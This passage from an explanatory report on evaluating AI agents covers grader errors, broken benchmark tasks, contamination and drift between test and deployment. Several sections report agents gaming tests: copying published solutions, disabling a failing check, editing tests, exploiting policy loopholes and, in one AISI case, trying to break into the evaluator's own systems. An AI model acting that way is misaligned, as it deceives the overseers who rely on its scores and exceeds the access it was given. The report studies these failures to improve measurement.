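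The study also doesn't show that the models couldn't do better. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise. METR also expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a new patch, because the code was old. They also agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and a single harness, and its newest model is more than a year old.

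*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests newer models against maintainers' standards. Open-source maintainers write criteria for each task, covering design and thoroughness as well as correctness, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These tasks are much larger than those in METR's study, and a low score on hard tasks doesn't measure how far tests and review diverge. But the results suggest that the best models still have difficulty satisfying maintainers when the task is large enough.

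### Work that no test can settle

In some work, a team can check every component automatically and still not know whether the whole is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 4.8, in a harness called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

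The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, all without human help on the engineering. One script reproduced every result. Both projects would have passed a checklist of those steps, but the human authors gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a handful of signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

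The reviewing program built into the harness never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this lenient verdict in their final reports. Both papers were bad, so the stricter program was right not to recommend them, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether it can recognize a good paper or just rejects everything. A program that rejects everything would never produce a false pass, but it would be useless as a grader.

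Two papers are too few to estimate a rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. The research team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the reviews were not borderline, and when the team reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, nearly all the same failures recurred. The case is most useful as a warning that composite graders, which add up checks on the parts of a job, can give a good score when the job was not done.

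### Broken tasks

The opposite error has received more attention from AI companies, perhaps because it makes their models look worse. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They extrapolated from 40 tasks that none of the top five agents could solve, 14 of which they judged invalid.

That figure was too low. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the tasks o3 did solve.

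Two examples show how a correct patch can fail. In a task from pylint, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original patch fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one.

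METR's maintainers found far fewer such cases. When they reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they disagreed with the grader on 1 of 27 tasks. But METR had not picked those tasks at random, and OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be more common. In its main comparison, METR assumed there were no false failures, and correcting for the rate it found made little difference.

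OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks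 are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, three of which mainly produce false failures:

- Overly strict tests demand details of the implementation that the prompt never specified, as in the pylint example.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
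- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. These produce false passes.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-led review did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because an incomplete solution that passes looks just like a complete one, whereas an unfair failure leaves evidence, such as an error message about a function nobody asked for. The audit of SWE-bench Verified could have found few, if any, false passes, since it examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail. Neither review of SWE-Bench Pro covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

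If the audit is right that 27.4% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or 14.4% by the engineers' count. Low-coverage tests can explain some of these passes but probably not all of them. In other cases the model must have guessed the unstated detail or remembered it. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 remembering such a detail on a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`. The parameter was not in the prompt, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. On a test with many unfair tasks, gains above a certain score may reflect luck and memory more than skill.

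Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that searches coding benchmarks for tests that depend on names or file paths the task description never states. In a benchmark called SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 graded milestones had at least one test that depended on a name or path an agent could not have inferred. Units of code that depended on a hidden name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units that did not. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents mostly unchanged. That is some reassurance for a company choosing between two agents, but not for a team that wants to know what share of its runs are correct, because the faulty tests distort the scores themselves.

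A grader's errors can also make the ranking of agents wrong. In one set of METR's tasks, described in Anthropic's guide, the instructions told the agent to optimize something up to a stated score, but the grader passed only results that exceeded it. Models that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed, while models that ignored it did better. Because these false failures fell mainly on the more obedient models, a team that trusted the ranking would have picked the wrong one.

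Ding also found that the frequency of hidden requirements depends on how people build a benchmark. They affected a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or language model summaries, and almost none where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. The refund team may have this problem if it made its tickets from old support cases and used the staff member's action as the answer key. For example, if the staff member added a £5 goodwill payment after a phone call, no agent can pass that ticket from the written record.

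Anthropic's guide suggests some checks that take little effort. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed, and both should be able to pass the task themselves. Each task should come with a reference solution that the grader accepts. If a strong model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants public benchmarks to publish such evidence alongside the scores, including any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A second score would also be useful inside a company. If the refund agent scores 92% on all 200 tickets and 97% on the 120 whose answer keys two people have checked, errors in the answer keys probably caused some of the failures, though the checked tickets may also be easier.

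### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 the benchmark's developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. About a week later they raised the figure to 95% and declared the benchmark solved.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers' own account, attributes most of the improvement to a change of harness, though people often cite this as a story about bad grading. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code instead of the developers' standard harness, and it scored 78% with the tasks and graders unchanged. Bad grading also played a part. One grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". The developers then checked the model's answers by hand, marked eight tasks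 as correct that the grader had scored wrongly, and dropped one task that depended on a dataset no longer online. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%.

About 36 of the 53 points came from the harness and 17 from the grading and the tasks. Only those 17 reflect faults in the test. The agent did fail the other tasks in the old harness, so the grader was right to fail it.

The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results, to allow for random variation. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Nobody noticed this fault while the best agents scored around 20%, because nearly all failures were genuine. Stronger agents also found correct methods that the developers had not foreseen.

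In general, the better an agent gets, the larger the share of its remaining failures that come from faults in the test. Suppose 5% of the tasks in a test are impossible to pass. Those tasks account for one in 16 failures if an agent fails 80% of the time, but half of its failures if it fails 10% of the time. The refund team therefore has good reason to examine each of its 16 failures.

Checking only the failed runs is a mistake, because correcting them can only raise the score. In the earlier example, the team would find the 4 false failures among the 16 and raise the score from 92% to 94%. Each correction would be justified, but the score would be further from the true figure of 85%. The 18 false passes would remain until someone also checked a sample of the passing runs.

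Corrections also need to cover every agent in a comparison. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both an automatic score of 77.78% and a hand-checked score of 95.5% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code has only an automatic score, 62.22%, because nobody rechecked its wrong answers by hand. The like-for-like difference is therefore the one between the automatic scores, about 16 points. Comparing Opus's hand-checked score with Sonnet's automatic score would put the difference at about 33 points.

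### The flight-booking loophole

In all these cases, someone who examined the run closely could say whether it was right. One well-known failure on τ²-bench is harder to judge. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's support agent to move their flights. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model noticed that the policy allows any passenger to change cabin and allows flight changes on tickets above basic economy. Its solution was to upgrade the ticket first, at extra cost to the customer, and then move the flights by two days. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

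The customer got what they asked for, but a correct run must also follow the operator's policy. The policy's wording allowed each step, so on a literal reading the grader was wrong to fail the run. But an airline may sell basic economy cheaply because those passengers cannot change their plans. If the airline meant the rule to block every way of making a change, the agent defeated the rule and the grader was right. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but grants that in other settings a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or an objective in a way its makers did not intend.

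Variants of the trick make the policy's wording harder to rely on. The model sometimes cancelled a booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. An agent could also upgrade the ticket, change the flight and downgrade again, which would give the customer the outcome the policy was meant to prevent. Every step follows the rules, but few airlines would accept that as good service.

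The task is defective by the two-expert standard, since one expert could pass the upgrade and another could fail it, both with good reasons. If the run must have a label, "false failure" is more defensible, because the agent could act only on the policy it was given, and that policy did not forbid the route. The airline is still entitled to forbid the route, and it can do so by writing the ban into the policy. When Anthropic tested a policy that explicitly ruled out every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

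The refund shop could have a similar gap. Suppose it refuses refunds after 30 days but exchanges faulty goods for a year, and an exchanged item starts a new 30-day period. An agent could offer a late customer an exchange, then a refund on the replacement. Whoever owns the refund policy should decide whether that run should pass, preferably before the ticket goes into the test set.

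## Passing a task without doing what it was meant to test

A pass may not show that an agent has the ability being tested, even when the grader judges the result correctly. Suppose the refund team built its test database from old support cases and forgot to delete a notes field recording the sum that staff paid. The agent opens an order, reads the note and pays that sum. The customer gets the correct amount and the agent breaks no constraint, so the grader rightly passes the run. But the team wrote the ticket to test whether the agent can apply the refund policy, and the agent never applied it.

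The agent took a shortcut, a way of passing that avoids the work the evaluator meant to test. Because this definition depends on the evaluator's purpose, an agent can take a shortcut without breaking any rule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "cheating" in this broad sense, and holds that an unintended solution spoils a measurement whether or not the model should have known better. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating more narrowly, as a shortcut that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Reading a note in an order that the agent is allowed to open is a shortcut but not cheating in AISI's sense.

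### Grader errors, legitimate surprises and contamination

Unlike a run that a grader wrongly passes, a run that takes a shortcut can produce a perfect output, so a stricter check of the output won't help. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task that asks an agent to work out which telecom records refer to the same entity. In one run, the agent wrote a program that worked this out from the records. In the other, it found the answers online and copied them into the required format. Both runs got full marks, which was correct judging by the submitted files alone.

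*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent that had to summarize a book chapter read the chapter, stopped, and submitted nothing. The grader gave it full marks, although the benchmark's own check had marked the submission invalid. This is better classed as a grader error than a shortcut, because the agent failed the task and did nothing to obtain the pass, and repairing the grader fixes the problem completely.

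An unexpected but legitimate solution does the intended work in a way the task's author did not foresee. In one task that Shao and colleagues examined, an agent had to write a robust program to play CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The test ran 100 rounds against each opponent and let the program keep some memory between rounds. The agent's program tried two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, recorded which won more often, and used that one for the rest. Shao and colleagues count this as a shortcut, which is defensible because the stated aim was a single strong design and the agent tuned its program to the exact format of the test. A player might reasonably reply that learning about an opponent is part of playing a long match. The same program would have been a good answer if the aim had been to win 100-round matches.

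Contamination means that the model saw the answers in training. An evaluator can close a shortcut by deleting a file or blocking a website, but neither step removes an answer the model has memorized. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case that is hard to classify. On a question from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's working led to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it answered 237, which is correct. Because nothing in the working leads to that answer, the run looks much like one in which an agent copies from a hidden file. But the transcript shows no lookup, and Anthropic found that rephrased AIME questions and official solutions had stayed in the training data despite its filters. Contamination is therefore the more likely explanation, and the remedy is to use new questions rather than to restrict further what the agent can access.

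### Agents that looked up the answers

In 2025 CAISI searched transcripts of its earlier agent tests for shortcuts, and people checked every successful case the search found. Some agents had looked up the answers. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 succeeded in three instances by finding published solutions online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair that already contained the fix. CAISI calls this "solution contamination", a confusing name because the agent finds the solution during the test, not in training. It can therefore happen even on tasks written after the model's release.

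Other agents satisfied the grader without solving the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that clearly would not work as a real fix. In one, it disabled the failing check instead of correcting the data that caused the failure. Such a run is both a shortcut and a false pass. On CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular security flaw to produce some effect on a server, five models produced the effect without using the flaw. For instance, GPT-4o took a server offline by flooding it with data.

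These successes had little effect on most scores. Two tasks out of 498 are worth 0.4 percentage points, and five are worth one point. Each success affects the score more on a small benchmark, where one task out of 40 is worth 2.5 points. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases and describes successful cheating as "relatively rare" on most of its benchmarks.

Attempts were far more common. All 14 models that CAISI ran on Cybench tried at least once to guess a solution from clues in the puzzle's description, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. In AISI's 2026 study of hacking tasks, every model it checked tried to cheat, and more capable models did not clearly try more often. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested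 by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An attempt inflates a score only if it works and nobody removes the run, so an attempt rate of 14% does not mean that the score is 14 points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

Even rare shortcuts can affect a comparison between models. CAISI points out that a loophole penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions, because they attempt the harder task and may fail. If the refund team compares two models on tickets with the leftover notes, the model that ignores the notes may score lower.

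### Test examples inside an official agent

Developers can build a shortcut into an agent, so that it doesn't have to look for one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested several models on τ-bench's airline tasks using an agent from the benchmark's official code. The agent's prompt included worked examples of good service. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, the team discovered that the examples included tasks from the test set, and it threw out every result from that agent.

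The harness supplied these answers in a file that anyone using the official agent would have loaded. The models had not seen them in training or searched for them. Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how much the leak raised the scores. Some of the benefit may have been legitimate, since good examples also help with tasks they don't contain, but nobody could separate that benefit from copying using the total scores alone.

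The refund team could easily make the same mistake. Someone improving the prompt might paste in a good conversation as an example without noticing that it came from one of the 200 held-out tickets. Searching the whole harness for text from those tickets would catch a direct copy but not a paraphrase.

Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench, a set of web-research questions, came across the official answers on a dataset-hosting site or in a research paper. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized a page from the benchmark and carried on with its own search, and in another, GPT-4.1 decided against using an answer it had found. Counting every discovered answer as a shortcut would therefore misclassify some honest runs.

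### The protocol-validity audit

Shao and colleagues built their July 2026 audit around this distinction. They say that a benchmark has protocol validity if an agent needs the intended capability to earn the score. An AI judge examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and asked the same questions about each:

1. Was something exposed? The test must have given the agent access to information or control that made a shortcut possible, such as a published solution or a readable answer file.
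2. Did the agent use it? An agent may ignore an exposed answer, come across it by accident, seek it out, or build something elaborate to exploit it.
3. Did the score mislead? The affected work must have received credit that overstates the intended capability.

If an agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it in its submission, its score is not misleading. The same is true if it copies exposed answers but receives no credit for them. A misleading score usually follows from an exploit, but the empty book summary received one even though the agent had exploited nothing.

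The transcripts are not a random sample. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious. For Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems, they collected 960 runs by two models and audited the 494 that passed. For AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, they audited one run of each of its 36 tasks and counted the tasks that offered a shortcut, whether or not the agent took it.

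On Frontier Science, they flagged the scores of 331 of the 494 passing runs (67.0%) as misleading. In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. The rates were similar for GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi-k2.6 (69.7%), which suggests that the fault lies mainly in the benchmark. The models passed 51% of all 960 attempts, or 17% if every flagged pass is counted as a failure. If the flags are right, the pass rate without the shortcut lies between those figures, because some agents that copied a solution might have solved the problem without it.

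The judge's flags are fairly reliable. On 53 runs that people had labelled by hand, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so it undercounted the copying.

AutoLab's rate, 24 of 36 or 66.7%, is almost identical, but it measures what is possible rather than what agents usually do. In one of those 24 tasks, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables, and it could have read the expected results in a folder. It wrote a genuine program and never opened the folder, so its score was sound, but the run still counts towards the 66.7%. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) also concerns what is possible. It describes an experiment in which a program built to exploit eight well-known benchmarks scored between 73% and 100% on them without solving a single task.

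Outside Frontier Science and AutoLab, the judge flagged 76 of 1,855 runs, about 4%, even though many of those runs came from the suspicious subsets. On several benchmarks it flagged none. Shortcuts seem concentrated in particular tests, so a team learns more by examining its own test than by subtracting an average percentage from its score.

To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, Shao and colleagues define the gap

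G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If the refund agent scores 0.92 with the leftover notes in the database and 0.80 after the team deletes them and runs the tickets again, G is 0.12.

The audit reports G for only five cases, from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. These were the cases where a comparison happened to be available, so their average would mean little. The gap of 1.00 comes from the empty book summary. Another case is a trap the researchers built themselves, and two come from problems that the makers of a different benchmark had already reported. In the remaining case, on Frontier Science, the gap is between runs that closely matched the source paper, averaging 0.850, and runs that did not, averaging 0.403. The runs that found the paper may also have differed in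 other ways, such as searching more persistently, so rerunning the same agent with the paper blocked would be a cleaner test.

Anthropic did something close to this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It identified 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in an unintended way, removed the leaked answers and ran those problems again. The model still got 8 right. For those problems G is 1 − 8/11, or about 0.27, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that takes a shortcut may well be able to solve the problem without it, so marking such runs as failures will sometimes underrate the agent.

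The effect on the overall benchmark score is the share of tasks on which the agent took a shortcut, multiplied by the average G for those tasks. If the refund agent read a leftover note on 20 of its 200 tickets, and the average G for those tickets is 0.5, the notes raised its score by five percentage points.

### "A win is a win"

Some developers see no problem here. The agent had a goal and reached it, and nobody complains when an employee finds a quicker way. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

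1. Users want a result and do not care how the agent gets it.
2. A pass shows that the agent got the result.
3. An agent that got the result in the test can get it the same way in real work.

If all of these are true, a pass earned through a shortcut is as good a reason to ship as any other pass.

Users generally don't care how an agent completes a task, as long as it breaks no constraints. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Nothing was damaged, but a customer using an agent to test one network would not want it to attack another, even if the attack worked.

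The premise about results fails whenever the pass is false. Someone who used o4-mini's patch would still have the bug and would have lost the check that revealed it. The premise holds when the output is correct, as with the copied telecom answers.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the agent can repeat its success, which depends on whether the same route would exist in deployment. The refund agent's leftover notes would not exist there, because when a new customer writes in, nobody has yet decided what to pay. As CAISI says of the software tasks, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look ahead to see how somebody else fixed it. In such cases, a pass shows only that the agent can copy an answer when one is available.

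Counting every pass as a success can produce absurd figures. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Counting detected cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. The larger figure was not believable, because METR had other evidence, including benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR trusts none of the three figures. When shortcuts are this common, rescoring the old runs is no substitute for closing the shortcuts and running the tasks again.

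The objection holds when the route exists in deployment and the user would be happy for the agent to take it. One AutoLab task asked for the shortest possible procedure for sorting 16 items by comparing them in pairs. The agent submitted a published procedure with 60 comparisons and got full marks. Shao and colleagues class the score as misleading because the task was meant to test whether the agent could search for a solution. They are right about search, since the pass is no evidence that the agent can discover new solutions. But it is good evidence that the agent can deliver known ones. An engineer who needs such a procedure should use the published one, so an agent that supplies it has done the job well.

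Whether a run counts as a success can also depend on what the evaluator is assessing. GPT-4o's flood of data did not show that it could exploit the security flaw CAISI had specified. But it would be a success for an attacker who only wanted the server offline, so somebody assessing that danger should count it.

A test can also mislead by banning too much. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a rule that forbade agents to look up any information about a security flaw beyond what they were given. CAISI relaxed it to let them download the target software's source code, because human researchers often do so, but kept the ban on looking up ready-made attacks. It also decided to run its programming tests entirely offline. This prevents agents from looking up the published fixes, but the score then leaves out some legitimate help that an agent with internet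 access would have in production.

If the refund team's live agent will have a tool for searching past cases, finding how staff handled a similar broken kettle is part of the job, and the test should allow it. But the search must exclude the case the team used to make the ticket, because a real customer's case will not yet have an answer on file.

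## How deployment differs from the test

Suppose the refund team has fixed all these problems, so the grader makes no mistakes and the agent earned each of its 184 passes by applying the policy. The 92% is then a sound estimate for tickets like those in the test, from customers like the simulated ones, on the test's own database and servers. All of these can change in live use, and the same agent may then get fewer tickets right.

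### A different mix of requests

An overall pass rate is a weighted average,

pass rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each w is the share of tickets of one kind and each p is the agent's pass rate on that kind. Suppose 150 of the test tickets are ordinary card payments, of which the agent passed 147 (98%), and 50 are orders paid partly by gift card, of which it passed 37 (74%). After Christmas, half of the shop's refund requests involve gift cards. The expected pass rate falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 74% = 86%, although the agent is as good as before at each kind of ticket. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in the test and those in use. When the inputs keep changing over time, the usual word is drift.

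If the team knows the new shares, it can recompute the score without rerunning the test. But the 74% comes from only 50 tickets, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84%, and that uncertainty now affects half of the total. Reweighting also can't account for requests the test never contained. If the shop starts selling subscriptions and these make up a tenth of tickets, an agent that still passes 92% of the others could pass anywhere from 83% to 93% overall.

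Drift can be as large as the effect of a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT from week to week. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during those weeks, so the users' requests may not explain all of the variation. If the refund team sees complaints fall in the week after a release, it can't assume that the new version caused the drop.

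### Customers who push back

The refund team simulates its customers with a language model, which is cheap and repeatable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the automatic grader stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

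The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, while people often gave a name and waited for questions. People also complained more and made more accusations.

For the refund agent, the details that simulated customers volunteer may matter more than their politeness. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example of a simulated customer giving a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. If every simulated customer opens with a name, an order number and a postcode, the test won't show whether the agent remembers to ask for them.

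The people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were role-playing and had none of their own money at stake. A real customer who is £60 out of pocket may well push harder, so the true gap could be larger. It could also be smaller for a team with a better simulator, since 77.8% was the top of the range.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgrades its simulated customer between two tests of its agent could therefore see a gain of several points that has nothing to do with the agent.

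Seshadri and colleagues also ran 18 of the tasks with real people. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with participants from the United States. The averages were close partly because larger differences between tasks offset each other. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, only 39.0% of the time. Some of this is a selection effect, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. But the simulator was still a poor guide to which tasks the agent would complete with people.

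The agent also served some groups of customers worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although the smaller group had only 22 people. A shop that tests with one simulated customer, who writes like a language model, would not detect such a gap.

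Telling the simulator to act more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Live tools and data

The refund team resets its test database before every trial, and only the agent changes it during the trial. In the live shop, a colleague may refund an order while the agent is still talking to the customer, or the warehouse may log a return a minute after the agent has looked for it. The agent would then be acting on outdated information. An agent that never rechecks an order can therefore pass every test but occasionally refund an order twice in the live shop.

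Rabanser and colleagues found that most models recover well from tool errors, but this is only partly reassuring about deployment. An agent that receives an error has a reason to try something else, but it has no such reason when a tool returns last month's refund policy in the usual format.

### The software that serves the model

Between the agent and its model there is another layer of software, which sends each request to a server and turns the model's probabilities into words. It can go wrong while the model, the prompt and the tools all stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year:

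- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the system spread its load.
- A faulty setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.
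- A compiler bug sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. It depended on details such as how many requests the server was handling together, and it could come and go when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Such a decline is easy to miss. If 0.8% of the refund agent's tickets went to the wrong servers and it failed all of them, that would add only one or two failures in 200 tickets, which is less than the standard error. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

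Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and by planning to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. A refund team that tests its agent on separate servers would likewise miss faults that occur only on its production servers.

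A later postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), concerns changes to the product around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Its evaluations had shown no decline during several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The original tests could have been accurate and still missed the decline, because they did not include the kind of work that suffered.

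Another of the complaints arose because Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. It made the change in March because long waits made the program look frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results with much less waiting, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It reversed the change about a month later.

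### Longer runs

A score on short tickets is weak evidence of how an agent will do on long ones. If a refund agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will pass 0.99⁸, or 92%, of typical test tickets that take eight steps, but only 79% of complicated live cases that take 24. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. They sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, but an early mistake can also stay in the conversation and mislead the agent at every later step.

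Some faults appear only in long or interrupted runs. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because unrelated experiments hid the bug from its staff.

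The refund agent could have the same bug and still pass every test. Its simulated customers answer within seconds, while a real customer may go to photograph the kettle and reply the next morning. To catch the bug, the team would need to include long pauses in some test tickets and run them on the version of the product that customers get. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It is also adding runs of thousands of turns to its pre-release safety tests, after finding serious misbehaviour in test runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

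### Whether the agent thinks it is in a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. The ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. For the refund agent, the clues might be that test customers all have order numbers between 1001 and 1200 and never make typing mistakes. If the agent suspects a test, it may check identities more carefully than it would in the shop, which would make the score too high. Or it may take more risks because no real money will move, which would make the score too low.

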